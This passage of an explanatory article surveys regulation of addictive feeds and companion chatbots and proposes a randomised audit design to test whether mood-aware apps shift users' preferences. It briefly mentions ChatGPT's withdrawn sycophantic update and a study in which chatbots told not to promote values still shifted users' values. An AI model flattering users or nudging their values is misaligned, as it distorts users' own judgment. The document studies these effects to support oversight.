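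The European Commission suggests that TikTok should rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to choose videos, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The changes would make the feed follow what people ask for, which can differ from their reflective preferences because the feed can also influence what they ask for. The proposed testing could cover this influence, but the Commission has not said whether it should.

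Two earlier preliminary findings concerned addictive design. In February the European Commission criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). Tracking these signs would have detected the increase in late-night viewing caused by the Chinese sleep campaign, but it can't show whether the campaign created a habit or revealed an existing taste. In July the Commission asked Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default on Instagram and Facebook, and to make their recommenders "less engagement-oriented" (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

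None of these findings is final. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) calls the Meta finding largely strategic and symbolic, and its legal basis contestable.

Only platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess these risks. The duty doesn't cover Netflix, because it streams its own catalogue and doesn't spread users' posts. Bot Mutiny reports that ChatGPT now has such duties as a very large search engine. OpenAI's future risk assessments might therefore cover problems like the sycophantic update it withdrew.

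### A wider rule on manipulative design

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would also cover Netflix and Spotify. Article 10 would ban any trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A regulator would have to prove only that this was likely, and would not have to show the significant harm that the AI Act requires. But the proposal concerns economic behaviour, so a change in what someone likes would count only if it affected something like a purchase or, perhaps, time spent on a paid service.

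The proposed Digital Fairness Act would also redefine vulnerability to include a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. That might cover a bereavement but probably not a bad day at work. The Commission's preferred option had included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising doesn't contain one, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text.

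### Rules for companion chatbots

Legislators have addressed emotional attachment more directly in chatbots. The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would require companion chatbots accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It would also cover general chatbots. Roeingh (2026) asks in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* how a provider could test for harm that may emerge only over time. The trials described earlier found small effects over three or four weeks, so a test lasting an afternoon would probably find none.

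California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a breach can sue, but must prove both the breach and the injury. An early draft would also have required operators to take steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging heavier use. Legislators removed that requirement, which came closest to regulating how chatbots form habits in users.

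New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Operators must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts. They must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it runs long. To enforce the law, the state's attorney general only has to show that an operator failed to meet these requirements.

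None of these rules requires a company or a regulator to measure whether people's preferences have changed. The draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 come closest. They would forbid providers of human-like chatbots from designing them to replace social contact or induce dependence, and would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Providers would also have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and intervene when either became extreme. A company would have to build a mood-aware system to comply, but it could still miss a change in preferences, because dependence and preferences can change independently, as seems to have happened in the month-long ChatGPT trial.

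## How to test whether a system serves or changes preferences

A test of whether an app has changed what people prefer has to compare its users with similar people who used something else, and measure both groups' preferences outside the app. A platform could run the test itself, or a regulator could hire an auditor. Researchers have already tried most parts of this method separately. A full trial would take about three months, with eight weeks of use followed by a four-week break (a washout period). It would measure preferences at the start, just before the break, and at the end.

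### Asking before the app has any influence

The auditor should ask people what they want before the app shows them anything, because it may influence their later answers. People should answer when they are rested and have time to think. Besides recording what they pick from a fixed menu, the auditor should ask how much of each kind of programme they would ideally like to watch, as Khambatta and colleagues did with news articles. The auditor should also ask whether they would be glad or sorry to be choosing more soothing clips and fewer thrillers in three months' time, because only an opinion given before such a change can't have been influenced by it.

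People can predict their own tastes fairly well. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses data from the film site MovieLens, which asked members to guess how they would rate films they hadn't seen. Their guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained. Members' guesses about other films could not replace a guess about the film itself, so an auditor should ask about particular titles as well as "soothing content" in general.

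These guesses are about enjoyment, though, and the nurse could correctly predict that she will enjoy a clip and still wish she didn't want it. The sample was also selective. Members made 26,020 guesses, but only 551 led to a usable later rating, and people tend to watch and rate films they expect to like.

A conversation may reveal more than a rating scale about what people prefer after reflection. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes having a language model guide people through a dialogue about their values. It cites consumer research in which people gave more stable answers after thinking about trade-offs.

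Interviewing people about their preferences may influence their answers. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 Americans write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read fixed considerations written by AI. The researchers had told the chatbots not to recommend a decision or promote any values, but people who had talked to one then gave personal interests 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more weight, relative to social interests, than the readers did. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task. Fixed written questions about trade-offs therefore seem safer, and if an auditor uses a conversation, every group should have the same one.

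### Three versions of the same app

The auditor then randomly assigns people to one of three versions with the same catalogue and layout:

- The mood-aware version uses an estimate of mood to choose what to show.
- The version without mood uses the same recommender but ignores mood.
- In the user-controlled version, people choose the themes and set the limits themselves.

Comparing the mood-aware version with the one that ignores mood isolates the effect of using mood. If the mood-aware version asks people how they feel, the other should ask too and discard the answer. Otherwise, people in one group would spend more time thinking about their feelings. Participants should know in advance that some versions ignore what they enter. The user-controlled version shows how people's tastes change when they make more of the decisions.

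New users make the best participants, as an experiment on X shows. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became slightly more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. Users who switched the other way didn't detectably change, although that part of the experiment had three times as many people. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was turned off. A trial that only stopped an app from using mood to choose content for existing users might likewise find no effect, even if the app had already changed their tastes.

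A large platform could easily run the random assignment. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment in which Netflix divided users into eight groups of about a million and showed each group more of one category, such as films or unscripted programmes. If everyone in two such groups took a choice test, Netflix could probably detect a difference of 0.2 percentage points. But MovieLens members left 98.8% of the prompts unanswered, and at that rate only about 12,000 people per group would take the test, enough to detect a difference of 1.8 percentage points. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't.

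Outsiders have fewer options. They can build their own service with a tool such as *WatchLens* (2026), which lets researchers change one part of a video site at a time. In its trial study, sessions were longer when the page around each video recommended similar videos rather than varied ones. An auditor could run all three versions on such a site, though people may use it differently from their own apps. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses AI agents to compare what X's feeds show. This can reveal how the feeds select posts, but testing whether people's tastes change requires a study of real people.

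### Choosing outside the app

Before the trial, at week 8 and after the washout, all participants choose one title from each of several pairs. Each pair has a soothing title and a livelier one, matched for length, quality and popularity. Both groups see the same pairs, so differences between menus can't affect the result. Participants should then get to watch something they picked, so that their choices have consequences.

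The auditor also has to prevent a passing mood from looking like a new taste. Chen and colleagues describe a rating as a sum of four parts:

rating = film's general appeal + person's generosity + personal match + noise of the occasion

"Noise" here includes the person's mood, who they are with and the particular evening. A preference shift changes the personal match, but a single test on a bad evening can't distinguish the match from the noise.

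The auditor should test people in at least two moods, such as neutral and low. With their consent, the auditor can induce each mood with a short film. This makes the groups comparable, but the mood may be weaker than one that follows a bad shift at work. The auditor can instead send the test when people report the right mood in daily life. That is more realistic, but if the mood-aware app keeps people up late, its users may be more tired than the comparison group when they take the test. An auditor could use films for the main result and everyday moods as a check.

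Testing people in different moods also shows what has changed. If the mood-aware group picks more soothing titles in both moods, they have probably come to like such content more in general. If they do so only when their mood is low, the app may have taught them to turn to soothing clips for relief. Testing them only in a neutral mood would miss this second effect.

### Four weeks without the app

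A washout, a period when the app no longer chooses the content, shows whether the difference lasts. If Rahman and colleagues had measured values only right after the conversations, they would have had no sign that the shift was temporary.

The final choice test should use menus that no recommender has personalised, because followed accounts, saved playlists and viewing histories can still influence what someone sees after the app is removed. In the sleep-reminder trial, for example, Luo and colleagues think the effect lasted because the app had learned from what people watched during the campaign. The auditor should also record what people use instead of the app during the washout, since someone who spends those weeks watching soothing clips on another service hasn't had a break from them.

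### Showing people how they changed

After the last choice test, the auditor shows each person their early and late choices and asks whether they are glad of the difference. In a similar check for *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues showed 530 participants the descriptions they had written about 22 months earlier of how an AI should behave. Everyone could edit their description, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences.

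People may agree with an old answer simply because it is theirs. An auditor can reduce this effect by asking for a new answer before showing the old one. The auditor can also ask people twice what they think of the change, before and after telling them which version they had used and what its developers had trained it to do. If approval falls sharply once people learn that the app was trained to lengthen their sessions, they may object to how the change came about, even if they like the result.

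Asking people whether the app influenced them can't replace the choice tests. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that personalised AI advice changed how people ranked their options, but detected no change in their confidence or their opinion of the AI. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that people's impressions of the chatbot didn't predict whose values had shifted.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. At each test, people make 21 choices in a neutral mood, and the auditor counts how many people pick the soothing title at least 11 times.

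| Time of test | Mood-aware version | Same app without mood | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Week 8 | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| After a four-week washout | 52% | 43% | 9 points |

By week 8, the mood-aware group had risen by 18 points. The control group had risen by 4, perhaps because of the season or the recommendations that both versions make. Subtracting the control group's rise leaves an effect of 14 points from using mood, of which 9 last through the washout.

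The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two final shares, 0.52 and 0.43. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is about 480 people per group. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 1,900 per group.

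A real trial would need more people, because some won't use their assigned version and others will drop out. In the X experiment, about 85% of participants said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed, and 82% of those who completed the first survey completed the last. If 15% of the mood-aware group didn't use their version and so didn't change, the 9 points would shrink to 7.65, and the auditor would need about 660 people per group at the end. If 18% dropped out, as in the X experiment, the auditor would have to start with about 810 per group.

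Even with 480 people per group, the 95% confidence interval around the 9-point difference runs from about 3 to 15. A difference after four weeks also may not be permanent. If the effect fades by 9% a week once the app stops choosing, a 14-point difference would fall to 9.6 after four weeks, close to the result here, and to 1.2 after six months. A further test at six months would help distinguish a fading habit from a more lasting taste.

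### How people's answers change the verdict

The 9-point difference between the groups shows that the app changed people's choices, but not whether they welcome the change. Suppose that, of every 100 people in the mood-aware group, 20 switched from mostly livelier to mostly soothing titles and 8 switched the other way, compared with 11 and 8 in the control group. The app then seems to account for about 9 of the 20 switches to soothing titles, but the comparison can't identify which people it influenced.

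Suppose also that 9 of the 11 people in the control group who moved towards soothing titles are glad they did. If the equivalent 11 people in the mood-aware group are just as pleased, the auditor can work out how the 9 extra people who moved in that group feel.

| People glad, out of the 20 who moved | People glad, out of the extra 9 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 9 | The app caused a change that people welcome |
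| 12 | 3 | Most people whose tastes the app changed don't welcome it |
| 9 | 0 | The app caused a change that nobody welcomes |

If 12 people are glad, a company could truthfully report that 60% of those whose tastes changed approve, even though only a third of those whose tastes changed because of the app do. The subtraction is uncertain because, in a trial with 480 people per group, it depends on the answers of only about 96 people in one group and 53 in the other. A trial would need to be larger to settle this question.

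What people said beforehand also matters:

| Before the trial | After the washout | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Would be glad | Glad | The app served a preference about how their tastes should develop |
| Would be glad | Sorry | They tried the change and didn't like it |
| Would be sorry | Glad | Unclear, because they may have learned something or adopted new standards |
| Would be sorry | Sorry | The app changed them against their reflective preferences |

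The mood-aware app may have failed its users even if the two groups end up with the same tastes. It could have kept them up late every night for eight weeks, so the auditor should also ask users about regret during the trial.

### Choosing a neutral comparison

Every feed influences its users, so the size of the effect depends on what the auditor compares the app with. To estimate preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues ideally wanted to know how people's tastes would develop if they could see and take in everything available. Nobody can do that, so the researchers used random recommendations as the baseline instead. Random recommendations also influence people, and few people would use an app that relied on them for eight weeks.

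In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) propose comparing a platform's feed with what each user would see without filtering, such as recent posts from accounts they follow. An auditor could do this without seeing the platform's code or users' private data. The researchers acknowledge that a user who likes conspiracy theories would still get them. In the X experiment, the algorithm had also already influenced whom people followed, so the unfiltered feed contains some of the influence that the comparison is supposed to measure. According to the AI-agent audit, X's two feeds also draw on different pools of posts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of ranking.

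The best way to measure the effect of using mood is to compare the app with an otherwise identical version that doesn't use it. The auditor should commit to this comparison before seeing any results. However, both versions may change people in the same way. If the share of people who prefer soothing content rises to 58% in both groups, the auditor will correctly find that using mood made no difference, but the app as a whole may have changed everyone. A comparison with the user-controlled version could reveal this, although its users still choose from themes that the company wrote.

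### When people approve because their standards changed

A month of soothing clips might persuade the nurse that thrillers are bad for her, and she would then approve of having given them up. It helps a little to ask whether she approves only after the washout, and to ask again some months later. Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement at a single end point, but mention requiring it over a longer period as an alternative.

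The auditor can also describe the change to the control group and ask whether they would be glad to have changed in the same way. Members of this group started with the same tastes on average, and the mood-aware version hasn't affected their standards. If 70% of people whose tastes changed approve but only 30% of the control group would, the app may have altered the standards people use to judge the change.

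But people in the control group may object to the change only because they don't know what they are missing, as someone who has never heard opera might. Letting them try the content first would help with tastes that develop quickly. For tastes that take months to develop, the auditor may be unable to tell whether users' standards changed or they just came to know the content better. In that case, the fairest verdict is "unresolved", and the company should at least ask future users before changing their preferences in the same way.

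### When asking changes the answer

Kanwal and Tran treat any attempt to elicit preferences as an intervention. They cite research in which people expressed different preferences depending on whether they chose between options, rated them or priced them. The effects can also last. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise that changed people's reported values for at least four weeks, which is the length of the proposed washout period.

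If every group answers the same questions, the effect of asking should largely cancel out when the auditor compares the groups. To check, the auditor can question a random part of each group only at the end. If the difference between versions is about the same with and without the early questions, those questions probably didn't distort it. The order of questions can matter too. Shi and colleagues asked people about their beliefs before they chose a listener in some studies and after they chose in another, to check whether choosing affected the beliefs.

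The effects of the questions won't cancel if the questions change how people respond to the app. After saying that she wants less late-night video, the nurse may notice what the app is doing and resist it. The trial would then underestimate the app's effect on ordinary users, who never answer such questions. The group that wasn't questioned at the start helps detect this, but the auditor has no starting answers to compare with their later ones.

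### Telling discovery from shaping

A taste that appears after eight weeks could be one the person already had. To test this, the auditor can show some of the control group a varied sample of soothing content for one evening after the washout, then repeat the choice test. If the share who mostly pick soothing titles immediately rises from 43% to 50%, up to 7 of the 9 lasting points could be preference discovery, because one evening was enough to produce them. If the share stays at 43%, weeks of repetition are a more likely cause.

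The auditor can also measure what people expect from each kind of content. Shi and colleagues asked people how supportive, judgemental, confidential and helpful they expected a listener to be, and later asked how the conversation had gone. If people choose something more often because it was better than they expected, discovery is the more natural explanation.

Neither method works well for tastes that require practice. A person may need ten evenings of opera to discover that they love it, but ten evenings of advertising might produce a similar taste. Brown argues that people partly find out what they want and partly create it, often through conversations with others. If so, some changes involve both discovery and shaping, and the auditor has to rely more on whether the person consented beforehand and approves afterwards.

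### What follows for design

Kanwal and Tran suggest that testing requirements should grow with a system's influence. A website that people use once a week to filter songs by mood doesn't need a three-month trial, but an assistant that people confide in every night might.

Users could tell the app how they feel and, separately, how they want to feel. This would avoid the confusion in Zeng's music experiment, where "sad" could mean either. The app should keep these answers apart from long-term tastes and let them expire, perhaps overnight, so that two bad months don't permanently shape someone's profile. People will sometimes skip the question or misjudge their mood, and a company could still use an honest answer to keep them watching.

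**User-set goals.** The nurse could ask the app to help her wind down by eleven or get back to longer films. She should set such goals when she is rested, and the app should remind her of them during use. In the trial by Barua and colleagues, one person who had the version without reminders forgot it existed. An auditor can also measure the app against the user's goals.

The user's controls also have to affect what the system recommends. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) includes measures of how much a user's recommendations would have changed if the user had behaved differently. If the nurse's feed would look almost the same whatever she asked for, her goals have little effect on it. Designers also have to decide what to do when goals conflict, and *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* notes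 that little is known about how people weigh one value against another.

Many feeds rank posts by adding up predicted reactions. In a simplified formula that Brown quotes, the chance of a like has a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 10. A company could leave predicted changes in mood out of such a sum. Alternatively, it could include them only when a user has asked for help with their mood, and limit how much they count so that flattery doesn't score higher than a useful answer. The company should also avoid using signs of low mood to time advertisements or subscription offers.

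Removing mood from the formula that chooses content won't stop the system from influencing users' emotions, so the company has to keep measuring how people feel, even if it doesn't train the system on the results. The company should also ask users whether they endorse changes in their preferences, but it shouldn't train on their answers, because the answers would then no longer be an independent check.

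**Periodic re-elicitation**, or asking people again what they want, helps because preferences also change for reasons unrelated to the app, so a goal from last year may no longer suit the person who set it. How often to ask depends on the question. The 92% agreement after 22 months suggests that broad statements can last a long time, while Chen and colleagues' results suggest asking about specific titles when people are deciding on them. Too many questions will annoy people, who will leave most of them unanswered.

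The app can also influence the answers by suggesting them. In Barua and colleagues' study, the share of prompts that users rejected fell by about 3 percentage points a session. The researchers take this as a sign that the prompts became more accurate, but users may also have come to accept what the system proposed. The app should therefore sometimes ask an open question without suggestions, and should keep the person's original answers. If the nurse compares each new answer only with the previous one, her tastes could change a lot through small steps that she approves one by one. She could judge the whole change if she saw what she wrote before she first used the app.
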